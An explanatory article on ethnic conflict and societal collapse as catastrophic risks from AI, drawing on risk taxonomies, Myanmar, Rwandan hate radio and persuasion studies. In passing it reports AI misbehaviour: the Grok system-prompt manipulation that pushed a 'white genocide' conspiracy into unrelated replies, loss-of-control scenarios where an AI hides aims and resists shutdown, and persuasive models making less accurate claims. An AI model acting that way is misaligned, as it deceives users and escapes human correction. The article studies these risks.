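# Ethnic conflict and societal collapse as catastrophic risks from AI

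## What is a societal-collapse scenario, and which ones have been proposed?

In writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), a societal-collapse scenario is an account of how AI could damage social order so badly that people turn on each other. Machine-written propaganda might turn one ethnic group against another, or automation might eliminate so many jobs that governments can no longer keep public order. Loss of control, where AI systems stop obeying people and do the harm themselves, is better known and more studied. Critch and Russell (2023) noted in *TASRA*, their classification of large-scale AI dangers, that most research papers on the subject had dealt with a single advanced system whose goals differ from its makers'.

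### The terms

Societal collapse is a rapid, lasting loss of the institutions that keep order, supply necessities and settle disputes across a large population. The fall of the Roman Empire is the usual example. Sabin Roman's chapter in *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. Complexity covers specialised jobs, central control, trade, the rule of law and a single government over a wide territory. An empire that breaks up into peaceful, well-fed villages has collapsed by Tainter's definition but not by the first. Roman counts the end of the Soviet Union as a collapse, although most former Soviet citizens still had police and courts the year after. A "rapid" loss can also take centuries, since Roman describes the Roman Empire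 as collapsing over some 400 years.

Ethnic conflict is organised violence in which attackers choose their victims, or leaders recruit their fighters, by ethnic, racial or religious group. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers and militias from the Hutu majority killed hundreds of thousands of Tutsi in about a hundred days. Some scholars of civil war reserve the term for conflicts in which fighters want something for their group, such as a state of its own, while others require only that the sides recruit along ethnic lines. Ethnic conflict can happen without societal collapse. Rwanda's government organised much of the killing through its army and local officials, so the state was still functioning.

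A catastrophic risk is the risk of harm to very large numbers of people, whether or not humanity recovers. The Black Death is a clear example of such harm, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts its toll at 200 million. The paper sets no minimum figure and refers to devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) suggests a threshold of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Beard and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it is a sudden disaster that governments and business together cannot control, if it causes serious harm on a global scale, or if critical global systems fail.

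The Holocaust passes Chin's test on deaths alone, but the Rwandan genocide and most ethnic wars do not. A worldwide breakdown of government and trade would pass even if it killed few people at first. To count as a catastrophic risk from AI, ethnic conflict would therefore have to be larger than most past cases, or many such conflicts would have to happen at once.

An existential risk is a narrower kind of risk, one that threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Chin treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, which includes an inescapable dystopia as well as extinction. Beard and colleagues suggest distinguishing extinction risk from existential risk, and point out that existential risk, the broader concept, depends on assumptions about which futures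 are desirable. Their book also gives an example of a collapse that could later become an existential catastrophe. Scientists who studied nuclear war in the 1980s, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich, could not rule out that scattered survivors would fail to rebuild their numbers and die out over decades or centuries.

An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely but is not itself such a catastrophe. A war between great powers is an example, because governments at war may take risks with dangerous technology that they would not take in peacetime. Critch and Russell use "risk factors" more loosely to describe racism, misinformation and election interference, which they think weaken humanity's ability to survive as a healthy civilisation.

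Loss of control, finally, is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. In the familiar version, a very capable system hides its aims, copies itself to other computers and resists shutdown. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same thing. Critch and Russell describe a slower version, "The Production Web", in which no machine rebels. Managers hand their decisions to software, fully automated companies outcompete the rest and trade more and more among themselves, and by the time people notice that these companies are using up farmland and drinking water, everyone depends on them. In Critch and Russell's best ending, people shut the companies down and then live through decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks,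 which seems wise because there is no sharp line between the gradual kind and collapse.

### Why societies collapse

Roman's chapter in Beard and colleagues groups theories of societal collapse by where they locate the cause. Some scholars blame nature or outsiders, citing exhausted soil for the Maya, lost forests for Easter Island, invaders for Rome and earthquakes for the Minoans. Others look inside the society. Ibn Khaldun argued in 1377 that the solidarity of a young society fades as its leaders grow remote from everyone else, and the historian Arnold Toynbee argued that a creative minority of problem-solvers turns into one that merely gives orders. Roman objects that none of these causes can explain on its own why collapse came when it did, since Rome had fought barbarians many times before, the Minoans had survived earlier earthquakes, and tension between classes is always present.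 Roman prefers theories built on feedback, in which several factors act on each other. In Tainter's theory, every problem a society solves leaves behind institutions and specialists that it must go on supporting, while each new solution yields less than the last. (The United States needed twice as many scientists and engineers in 1958 as in 1946 to reach the same number of patent applications.) Eventually the society has little left to meet the next shock. Peter Turchin and others have built mathematical models of feedback in which population, elites and the state stabilize or destabilize one another. A scenario about AI should therefore explain both what the shock is and why the society was fragile when it came, or how AI made it fragile.

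### The proposed catastrophes

In all of these scenarios, people do most of the harm to each other. AI gives them a motive or the means to fight, or makes institutions too weak to prevent it.

Job loss is the most obvious motive for unrest. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan, warned at the 2026 World Economic Forum that a rapid roll-out of AI would cause "civil unrest" unless governments and companies worked together to soften its effect on jobs, Computer Weekly reported. Chin similarly lists political instability and societal breakdown as possible responses to mass unemployment.

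Critch and Russell raise the hope that states might one day settle wars by having drones fight only other drones, with nobody killed. They then observe that the same technology is not far from drones that kill people en masse.

Scenarios in which institutions weaken are less dramatic but perhaps more plausible. In "The Corrupt Mediator", also by Critch and Russell, governments use an AI tool to negotiate laws and treaties. Its makers have trained it to keep users engaged, which is easier to measure than whether it helps them. So it settles small disputes to the satisfaction of the staff involved while making the agreements between their governments increasingly complicated. Although nobody wants it, trade declines and wars become more frequent.

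Most of these scenarios don't require an AI system to disobey anyone. Critch and Russell stress that large-scale harm can come from people misusing systems that do what their users ask, or from many systems interacting. A popular remedy, making AI better at following its user's wishes, therefore wouldn't help against a user who wants to commit a massacre.

Chin cites the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" catastrophes, caused by one abrupt event, and "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down.

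The table lists the main proposals. The works in the middle column state each idea but may not have been the first to do so.

| Proposed catastrophe | Author and year | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Incited ethnic violence | Critch and Russell, 2023 | Machine-written hate speech leaks and gives people who want to incite hatred new material |
| Group-targeted autonomous weapons | Critch and Russell, 2023 | Armed drones make it possible to kill members of a targeted population in large numbers |
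| Unrest from job loss | Chin, 2025; Dimon, 2026, in Computer Weekly | Automation puts many people out of work, and disorder follows |
| War over AI | Critch and Russell, 2023 | Powerful AI systems are what the war is about: who controls them, and for what use |
| Loss of shared facts | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023; Slattery and colleagues, 2026 | Persuasive or personalised content leaves people without a common picture of reality |
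| Many harms combining | Kasirzadeh, cited by Chin, 2025 | Smaller harms from AI add up until society cannot absorb a shock |

Some of these scenarios are described in little detail. In the hate-speech story, a social media company has a language model write hateful arguments to train its filters. The collection leaks, and people reuse the lines as "scientifically proven insults". Critch and Russell call the global impact highly negative, but they describe no deaths and no attacks by one ethnic group on another. Their passage on drones mentions populations that have been the target of mass killing, but doesn't say what kind of populations. The war over AI appears in only one sentence, in a discussion of how sharing control of powerful systems might prevent such a war. Critch and Russell offer the stories as illustrations and assign them no probabilities. Dimon's remark is a conditional warning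 from a banker.

### Where the risk classifications put them

The best-known lists of AI risks have no entry for ethnic conflict or societal collapse, though they include factors that could contribute to them under other headings.

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by source into four categories: malicious use (deliberate harm), an AI race (competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems), organisational risks (accidents at the bodies that build or use AI), and rogue AIs (systems that people fail to control). They place propaganda and the erosion of "consensus reality" under malicious use, and autonomous weapons and mass unemployment under the AI race. The leaked hate speech would begin as an organisational accident and become malicious use once somebody posted it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that severe malicious use could destabilise society and make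 other risks more likely, but their summary lists neither ethnic conflict nor collapse as a hazard, whereas loss of control has its own category.

In the much larger MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications into seven domains and 24 subdomains. No subdomain is called ethnic conflict, war or collapse. Hate speech appears under toxic content, the loss of consensus reality under misinformation, lethal autonomous weapons under misuse, and job loss under socioeconomic harm. Individual entries may well describe ethnic violence, but a reader going by the headings would not find them.

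This has more to do with Slattery and colleagues' method than with a lack of interest in human wrongdoing. They attribute 38% of the risks to human decisions, against 42% to AI systems, and the most common pattern in their data is deliberate human action after a system's release. But when they classified risks by cause, they left out descriptions too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", which is close to a definition of collapse. They also acknowledge that the repository could not capture interactions between risks, and an accumulative catastrophe consists of such interactions.

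*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It has a section on loss of control under malfunctions and one on labour market impacts under systemic risks, but no section heading mentions ethnic conflict, war or collapse. This may be partly because the 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops subjects such as bias and privacy that the 2025 edition covered. The section on building societal resilience appears with the remedies.

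Critch and Russell designed their own scheme to be exhaustive, so every collapse must fit somewhere in it. They classify collapses by who is accountable, based on whether the technology has identifiable makers, whether those makers expected a large impact or foresaw harm, whether they intended that harm, and whether they act for a state. A massacre by drone would fall into one class if a criminal gang had made the weapon and into another if a government had.

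All of these schemes, apart from the repository's division by domain, sort risks mainly by source. Ethnic conflict and collapse are outcomes that can have many sources. Chin notes that the literature often neglects such second-order effects, the consequences of consequences. Testing tends to neglect them too. According to Chin, leading AI companies typically test their models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for skill at cyberattack and for signs of sudden loss of control. A company can run those tests in its own laboratory. It would have much more trouble testing for unrest or ethnic violence, which depend on the society around the model as well as on the model.

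## How could AI set off violence between ethnic groups?

The argument that AI could set off ethnic violence is easiest to judge as a chain of events. Two groups already have a grievance, perhaps an old massacre or a quarrel over land. Messages portray one group as a threat to the other. Leaders who stand to gain from violence spread those messages and organise attackers, and the state either fails to stop them or joins in. The victims' group retaliates, which seems to confirm what the messages claimed, and the fighting spreads.

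Most claims about how AI could set off ethnic violence concern hateful messages, because software can write them or control who sees them. But violence also requires people with a grievance, ambitious leaders, and a government that is weak or complicit. The same volume of hateful posts could therefore precede a massacre in one country and lead to no violence in another.

### Why neighbours turn on each other

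*The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (Posen, 1993) explains ethnic war using the theory of relations between states. When an empire or a multi-ethnic state collapses, no government is left to protect the groups within it, so each has to see to its own safety. If one group arms to defend itself, its neighbours fear it might attack, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. This security dilemma can lead to war even if nobody wants one. Ancient hatred, the popular explanation, doesn't account for why Serbs and Croats went to war in the early 1990s while Russians and Ukrainians got along fairly well.

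The dilemma is worst when people cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. New groups rarely have many tanks or aircraft, so their strength depends on how many people they can mobilise and how committed those people are. Solidarity itself therefore looks threatening to other groups. The dilemma also gets worse when attacking works better than defending. This is often the case where pockets of one group live surrounded by another, since their kin may see a quick offensive as the only way to protect them. Attackers also need few weapons, because a small band with machine guns and mortars can frighten a whole town into leaving.

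Messages matter because each group has to guess what its neighbours intend. Posen expects it to judge them by how they have behaved in the past when nobody restrained them. This history is usually oral and exaggerated, and few people have checked it against the other side's version. Politicians competing for power repeat it in speeches, the mass media spread it, and the neighbours notice and do the same. In Yugoslavia, Serbs remembered the Second World War, in which, by Posen's figures, nearly 500,000 of them died, many of them civilians murdered by Croatian fascists. In 1990 the Croatian authorities reclassified the Serbs in Croatia as a minority and asked them to take a loyalty oath, while the Yugoslav army impounded heavy weapons stored in Croatia. Each side interpreted the other's moves in light of that war.

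Other scholars put more of the blame on leaders. A politician about to lose office over corruption or a failing economy has a reason to exaggerate an ethnic threat, because voters who come to care more about the threat than about those problems may keep the politician in office. Posen accepts that new leaders may "play the nationalist card", but thinks that very little rabble-rousing is enough to make a situation dangerous where the security dilemma is intense.

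The two explanations suggest different levels of risk from AI. If frightened groups need little persuading, easily produced propaganda adds little, because speeches and radio would have been enough. If leaders have to work hard to alarm a public that isn't frightened, a tool that makes this easier could matter much more, provided that messages change behaviour at all.

Posen's theory fits Rwanda poorly because it describes groups that no longer have a state governing them, whereas in Rwanda the state organised the killing. In 1993, he judged that Russia and Ukraine had little reason to fight, partly because both had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil. Ukraine gave up its weapons, which Posen had warned could be dangerous, and Russia later invaded. However, the invasion was an attack by an established state rather than the panic among neighbours that his theory describes.

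### Ranking what people see

AI could contribute to violence between ethnic groups in at least three ways. It can rank what people see, as the software behind a social media feed does. It can produce the messages they see. Or it can act as an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one.

The main example involving ranking algorithms is Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's security forces began a campaign to drive the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in a mostly Buddhist country, out of northern Rakhine State. They killed thousands and drove over 700,000 people into Bangladesh, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). Discrimination against the Rohingya was long-standing, and the head of the army, Min Aung Hlaing, posted on Facebook that the country had "no Rohingya race". A UN fact-finding mission's 2018 report to the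 Human Rights Council describes how the Rohingya armed group ARSA emerged in response to violence in 2012 and growing state oppression. ARSA killed nine police officers in October 2016, and the army retaliated with an operation from which 87,000 Rohingya fled. New ARSA attacks came just before the much larger campaign of 2017.

For most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. People linked to the military and to radical Buddhist groups flooded it with posts that portrayed the Rohingya as subhuman invaders. They wrote these posts without AI, but Amnesty International charges that Facebook's software then showed them to more people because inflammatory posts hold attention. The feed is designed to keep people on the platform so that the company earns more from advertising.

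Facebook supported a local campaign against hate speech by releasing flower stickers that users could post under hateful messages. According to an activist who had promoted the campaign, the software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and showed the post to more people.

Amnesty also draws on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. Company research in 2016 found that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. According to a July 2019 document, the company acted on about 2% of hate speech. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, admitted in 2018 that it had not been "doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence. When Amnesty asked what it had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from amplifying hatred, Meta replied that it had invested significantly in Myanmar since then,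 but could not discuss the earlier period because of lawsuits.

Amnesty concludes that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm. Its evidence that the software favoured divisive posts is strong, although the internal documents quoted here describe Facebook in general, and those from 2019 were written after the killings. It is much harder to tell how many people would have died anyway, and the UN investigators were careful about this. In March 2018 they said Facebook had played a "determining" role, as reported in TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence*. In their later report to the UN Human Rights Council, they called the role of social media "significant" and asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

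In the same report, the investigators concluded that the army had planned the operations. Early in August 2017, before that month's ARSA attacks, the army flew in soldiers from two light infantry divisions, and local Rakhine men received weapons. Soldiers under orders can burn a village without being incited by Facebook posts. Facebook's ranking of posts probably had more influence on civilians, some of whom joined in the looting and killing, and on a public that might otherwise have objected.

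In the city of Mandalay, the link between a post and an attack was more direct. In July 2014, a viral Facebook post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl there. Deadly riots between Buddhists and Muslims followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. A rumour like that can also spread between friends without a ranking algorithm, so even here it is uncertain how much the algorithm contributed. Neither case comes close to the several million deaths that Chin suggests as a threshold for a catastrophe.

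### Producing the messages

In a story by Critch and Russell, a social media company's text generator produces hate speech. Its inventive arguments help the company build very robust filters, but the collection then leaks by accident, and people reuse its contents as "scientifically proven insults".

The story illustrates the second of Critch and Russell's six types of risk, "bigger than expected", in which a technology has a major effect on society that its makers did not expect. They compare it to a laboratory leak. They recommend professional standards and systems that can predict whether an action will have a large impact, but concede that such methods were still preliminary and that nobody had applied them to language systems.

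The leak probably wouldn't do much harm, because people who incite hatred don't seem to be short of good material. Amnesty International quotes a comment from Myanmar that called Muslims "dogs" who should be shot, which took no ingenuity to write. The company has also just used the leaked lines to help build a filter, so they would probably spread on other platforms or in private messages. The "scientifically proven" label may be the most plausible part of the story, because it gives an insult an authority that an ordinary troll can't. But a leak matters less now that people can download a language model and have it write new insults.

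Writers on atrocity prevention worry more about people deliberately using AI to produce propaganda. Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities* first argues that AI makes this cheaper, citing Venezuela, where AI-made newsreaders presented government propaganda in hundreds of videos. The article also expects propagandists to tailor messages to each person's beliefs. Its example is the robocalls to New Hampshire voters in January 2024 that faked President Biden's voice, but those calls were a mass message, so they show only that his voice could be imitated.

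A subtler technique is what Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, calls a compositional deepfake, in which a propagandist places invented events between real ones to create a persuasive false history. If Posen is right that groups judge each other by their past conduct, this would be an effective way to make one group fear another. A fake video of neighbours collecting weapons might be even more dangerous, because people who think that whoever strikes first will win may attack before anyone checks whether the video is real.

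Fakes can also help perpetrators escape blame. Once people know that videos can be faked, a government can dismiss real footage of a massacre, an effect the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend." Just Security reports that parties in court have already tried this with genuine evidence of grave violations. Such denials could make outsiders slower to intervene, weakening one of the few checks on a state that takes part in the killing. However, the article's examples of AI-made content are mostly political propaganda, and it does not link any of them to an attack by one ethnic group on another.

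In May 2025 the chatbot Grok spread a story of ethnic threat to people who hadn't asked about the subject. For a day, its replies to posts on X about baseball, Medicaid and the new pope brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked conspiracy theory. Elon Musk's company xAI, which owns Grok, acknowledged the incident the next day and blamed an unauthorised modification by a rogue employee. This account comes from *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* (Foulds, Feldman and Pan, 2025), an article republished by The News Minute.

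Foulds and his co-authors, who are computer scientists, trace the replies to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator adds to every user's question. Companies normally use these instructions to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. The exact wording of Grok's instructions is unknown, but independent researchers produced similar replies by adding an instruction to treat the genocide claims as true and cite the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer".

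The article reports no violence as a result. Still, the incident is more worrying than the leak in one respect, because a change to a system prompt can reach every user of a chatbot at once, in many countries. Grok's replies were so out of place that they were easy to notice. A change that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

Foulds and colleagues warn that a future chatbot could nudge vulnerable people towards violence, and point out that around 3% of employees click on phishing links. The comparison is weak because clicking on a link takes a second and seems harmless, while attacking a neighbour risks prison or death.

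A clash in the Indian city of Ujjain in September 2026 comes closer to the scenario. A court had allowed the removal of part of a mosque, the Shahi Masjid, to widen a road, and the mosque's representatives had agreed to do the work themselves. According to the police, people then circulated AI-made videos of an excavator demolishing the whole building. NDTV's *How Misleading AI Videos, Images On Mosque Demolition Fuelled Ujjain Unrest* describes how some messages compared the Shahi Masjid to the Babri mosque, whose destruction by a Hindu crowd in 1992 led to deadly riots across India. Thousands of people gathered overnight. On 28 September some of them threw stones, and the police responded with batons and tear gas. Mehta (2026) reports in *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive; 10 Booked, 2,500 Police Deployed* that six officers were injured.

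The crowd fought the police, not members of another religion, and the city was calm the next day. The videos probably made an existing quarrel worse, but how much they contributed is also uncertain. The Free Press Journal's *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Clash* reports that part of the mosque really was being demolished and that a faction of its committee opposed this. Ordinary Instagram posts had also urged people to assemble. The claim that the videos mobilised the crowd comes from the police, who may prefer to blame a fake video rather than a real demolition, and neither outlet mentions an independent check.

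Police in Mangaluru, in southern India, arrested a man in March 2026 over an AI-altered video that they believe he shared to stir up hatred between communities. *Man held for sharing AI-doctored video*, The Hans India's report on the arrest, mentions no violence.

### Acting through agents

An AI agent could run hundreds of social media accounts, test which rumours spread best and rewrite the rest, without a person approving each post. This might matter because, in Posen's account, small bands of fanatics can start a conflict that most people on both sides would have avoided. Agents could let such a band pass itself off as a mass movement. Just Security describes a modest precedent in Burkina Faso, where researchers identified AI-made avatars that posed as Americans and "pan-Africanists" and urged support for the new military government.

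The evidence from Myanmar, Grok and Ujjain covers AI ranking and producing content, not AI agents. People wrote the posts in Myanmar, and the police in Ujjain are looking for human suspects. Grok comes closest to an agent because it published its replies automatically, but it was following an instruction someone had given it. Agents would also replace only the propagandists. People would still have to be willing to kill, unless AI supplied the weapons as well.

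### Early warning

AI could also help prevent ethnic violence. The Sudikoff Interdisciplinary Seminar on Genocide Prevention's *Generative AI, Mass Atrocities, and Atrocity Prevention* (2025) discusses both the risk of incitement and possible uses of AI in early warning, public education, counter-messaging and humanitarian aid. Just Security explains in more detail how AI could help with early warning. Analysts who watch a region for signs of violence have far more social media posts, news reports and satellite images than they can review. AI can search this material for patterns in hate speech or unrest, and might be most useful in places that few analysts are watching.

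Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports that a year of monitoring Facebook, Telegram and TikTok identified 612 posts containing actionable hate speech. Software could check far more posts with much less labour. But hateful posts are far more common than massacres, so a system that looked only for hate speech would raise many false alarms. It would work better if it also tracked the other steps that lead to violence. In Rakhine, for example, the arrival of troops in early August 2017 was a more specific warning than any post.

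A good warning doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Amnesty International found that local activists repeatedly warned Meta about Myanmar between 2012 and 2017, and that some travelled to its California headquarters to tell the company it risked contributing to a genocide. In mid-2014, Meta had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the whole country, based in Dublin.

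## How much can messages change whether groups fight?

AI could incite ethnic violence only if what people read and hear affects whether they attack their neighbours. Economists and political scientists have tested this for radio and, less directly, for social media. For AI, the best evidence so far comes from experiments on whether chatbots can change opinions or persuade people to give money.

The effect is hard to measure because hateful media and hateful people tend to be found in the same places. Propagandists broadcast where they expect a sympathetic audience, and people who already hate a group look for media that confirms their views. A town with many listeners and many killings might have had just as many killings without the radio. The more convincing studies therefore use accidents, such as a hill blocking a signal or a server failing, that cut some people off from messages that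 similar people still receive.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Hutu extremists founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which went on air in July 1993, nine months before the Rwandan genocide. It quickly became the most popular station in the country. Its presenters called Tutsi "cockroaches". Once the killing began, they made clear that the government wanted Hutu to take part and would not punish anyone for murdering Tutsi or taking their property. Hutu who refused risked being treated as accomplices of the enemy.

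Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence the station caused. Rwanda is hilly, so a village's reception depended partly on whether a hill happened to stand between it and a transmitter. He used transmitter records and digital maps to predict reception in 1,065 villages. He then compared villages within the same commune, the administrative unit above the village, and adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by how many people local courts later prosecuted for violence in each village.

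Villages with full reception had 62 to 69% more prosecutions than villages with none. Few villages had full reception, so the national effect was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 10% of all participation, or some 51,000 people, to the station. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the state broadcaster, made no measurable difference. Its programmes were much less extreme, which suggests that the content of broadcasts mattered, not just access to a radio.

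The station's influence on organised killers was much larger. By the same estimate, it accounted for 29% of participation in militia violence but only 6.5% of participation by other civilians, and the civilian result is statistically weak. About 6,000 people joined militias because their own village could hear the station, and about 16,000 joined because other villages within ten kilometres could. The effect likely spread between villages because the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then went from village to village recruiting others. It was stronger where fewer Hutu had been to school and where Tutsi were a smaller minority.

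Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of violence, partly because fewer witnesses survived to accuse the killers where they were most thorough. Yanagizawa-Drott checked the result against a household survey of deaths and again found more deaths where reception was good. He calculates that the station may have caused about 50,000 deaths, but calls this speculative because it assumes that deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions. His study estimates how many more people joined a genocide that the government was already organising. It doesn't show whether the genocide would have happened without RTLM, or whether its leaders would have found another way to reach the same people.

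A more basic problem is that Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on who was listening. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that reception may be a poor guide to who heard the broadcasts. On average, the signal covered only about a fifth of a village's land. But Rwandans listened in bars, in markets and at each other's houses, and they may well have carried radios to hillside fields where the signal was better. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Danning also found that Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model predicted prosecutions no worse when reception was left out.

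Danning worked for an American free-speech organisation and may have been inclined to doubt that speech leads to killing, but the objection is fair. It doesn't refute the 10% estimate, although that figure is best read as rough. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the comparison would usually understate the station's effect. An influence on a tenth of participation might also be too small to improve predictions much when villages differ in so many other ways.

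In 2002 the political scientist Scott Straus surveyed 210 men and women convicted of taking part in the Rwandan genocide, chosen at random in 15 prisons from those who had confessed. Straus reports in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that about 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part. Nobody named it as the most important reason. Most had joined after someone asked or ordered them to in person, usually a local official or a group of violent men who went from house to house or recruited in bars and markets. The paper condenses Straus's 2007 article *What Is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*, which rejects the common view that the radio station RTLM was a main cause of the genocide.

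Straus also argues from timing. Most of the killing took place in April 1994, but the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. However, only four of the 34 transcripts he analysed are definitely from the first month, so the worst broadcasts of April may be lost. He also argues that violence began early in many places that RTLM did not reach. For this he relied on a technician's testimony that the station's transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than its 100-watt transmitter in the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott, using data from the government's broadcasting agency, gives the Muhe transmitter 1,000 watts. If that is right, RTLM reached further than Straus thought, which weakens this part of his case.

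Prisoners may lie about why they killed, but few blamed the radio, even though it would have been a convenient excuse. They may be less reliable about indirect influence. A man whose neighbour recruited him would truthfully answer that radio played no part, even if the neighbour had been listening to RTLM all week. Straus found that the minority who said radio had incited them committed more violence and were more likely to have led the killing, although they may have been the most hateful to begin with. The survey and the village data are therefore compatible. Radio seems to have encouraged a small number of organisers, who recruited most of the others face to face.

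The effect of messages also depends on earlier attitudes. In research that Danning summarises, Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio led to more denunciations of Jews in parts of Germany with a long history of antisemitism, but fewer where antisemitism had been rare. DellaVigna and colleagues found that Croatian villages with good reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme nationalist parties. This roughly fits Posen's security dilemma, since each group's broadcasts can alarm the other.

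### Facebook and attitudes towards other groups

Unlike on RTLM, most of what people see on social media comes from other users, and no government has to be behind it. The closest equivalent to the Rwandan study is from Germany, which took in around a million refugees in 2015 and 2016. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, examined 3,335 anti-refugee incidents recorded by two charities between January 2015 and early 2017. About two thirds were cases of damage to refugees' homes, 534 were assaults, and 225 were arson.

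To measure how heated the online debate was, they counted each week's posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party. They measured each town's exposure by the share of its population active on that page. In weeks with many posts, attacks increased more in towns with many such users than in otherwise similar towns with few. Posts on the same page about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks. The link between refugee posts and attacks was weaker in weeks when other news, such as the European football championship, competed for attention.

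Towns with many AfD supporters might react more strongly to bad news about refugees even without Facebook, so Müller and Schwarz ran two checks. First, they measured Facebook use in a way unrelated to politics, by counting followers of a page for the chocolate spread Nutella, and found a similar pattern. Second, they found that the link between online posts and attacks disappeared during nationwide Facebook outages and local internet failures.

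The outages are the most persuasive part of the study, but they provide little data. Only about nine of the 111 weeks had a major Facebook outage. There were hundreds of local internet failures, but the average municipality had only about seven attacks per thousand weeks. Even if the failures had no effect, we would expect only a few attacks during all of them combined. A few more or fewer attacks could therefore change the result.

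Müller and Schwarz think Facebook spreads feelings that have other causes and pushes some potential attackers into acting. They don't claim that it creates hatred "out of thin air". In the version published in 2021, they add that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports. Germany had a working police force, and the attacks on refugees were scattered and mostly on property. The study is good evidence that online posts can affect hate crime, but this hate crime was far smaller in scale and less organised than the violence of an ethnic war.

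An experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina points the other way. Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) fought a war there in the 1990s and still disagree bitterly about it. In *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, Asimovic and colleagues (2021) paid a randomly chosen group of users to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019. They chose the week of the anniversary of the Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces had killed some 8,000 Bosniak men and boys, because they expected many hostile posts. Those who left Facebook ended the week with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

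The reason may be that many Bosnians rarely meet members of other groups offline. The effect appeared mainly among people in ethnically uniform places, who might encounter a wider range of people on Facebook than in their own neighborhood. The sample was only a few hundred people, and a week is a short time. The study also relied on participants' reports of their own attitudes and did not measure their behavior. But random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of users with non-users, and it is a reason not to assume that less social media means less ethnic hostility.

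Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run much larger experiments that changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking with the newest posts first for three months. People spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues showed some 23,000 users about a third less content from people and pages that shared their politics. This had no measurable effect on how extreme their views were or how much they disliked the other party.

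These null results are hard to dismiss because the samples were large, but they apply to a narrow question. Adults who had used Facebook for years were unlikely to change their politics in three months, especially while their friends kept using the old feed. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison may have been milder than usual. Dislike between Democrats and Republicans also differs from ethnic hatred, although the two overlap.

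The German and American results could also both be right because the American experiments measured average attitudes, whereas at most a few thousand people carried out the German attacks. If a feed pushed one user in 50,000 into arson and left nearly everyone else unaffected, a survey of 23,000 people would almost certainly miss the effect. That one arsonist matters a great deal for ordinary crime but probably less for ethnic war, unless they can recruit others or provoke the other group into retaliating.

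### Persuasion by AI

AI systems have become very good at persuasion. In the preprint *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), they out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations show that AI systems can influence what people do, not just the opinions they give in a survey.

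An earlier experiment helps explain how AI persuades people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with various language models. The models persuaded best when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but the training that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a percentage point on average. This suggests that propagandists might gain more from using AI to produce long lists of confident, partly false claims about a minority than from the personalized messages that many people fear.

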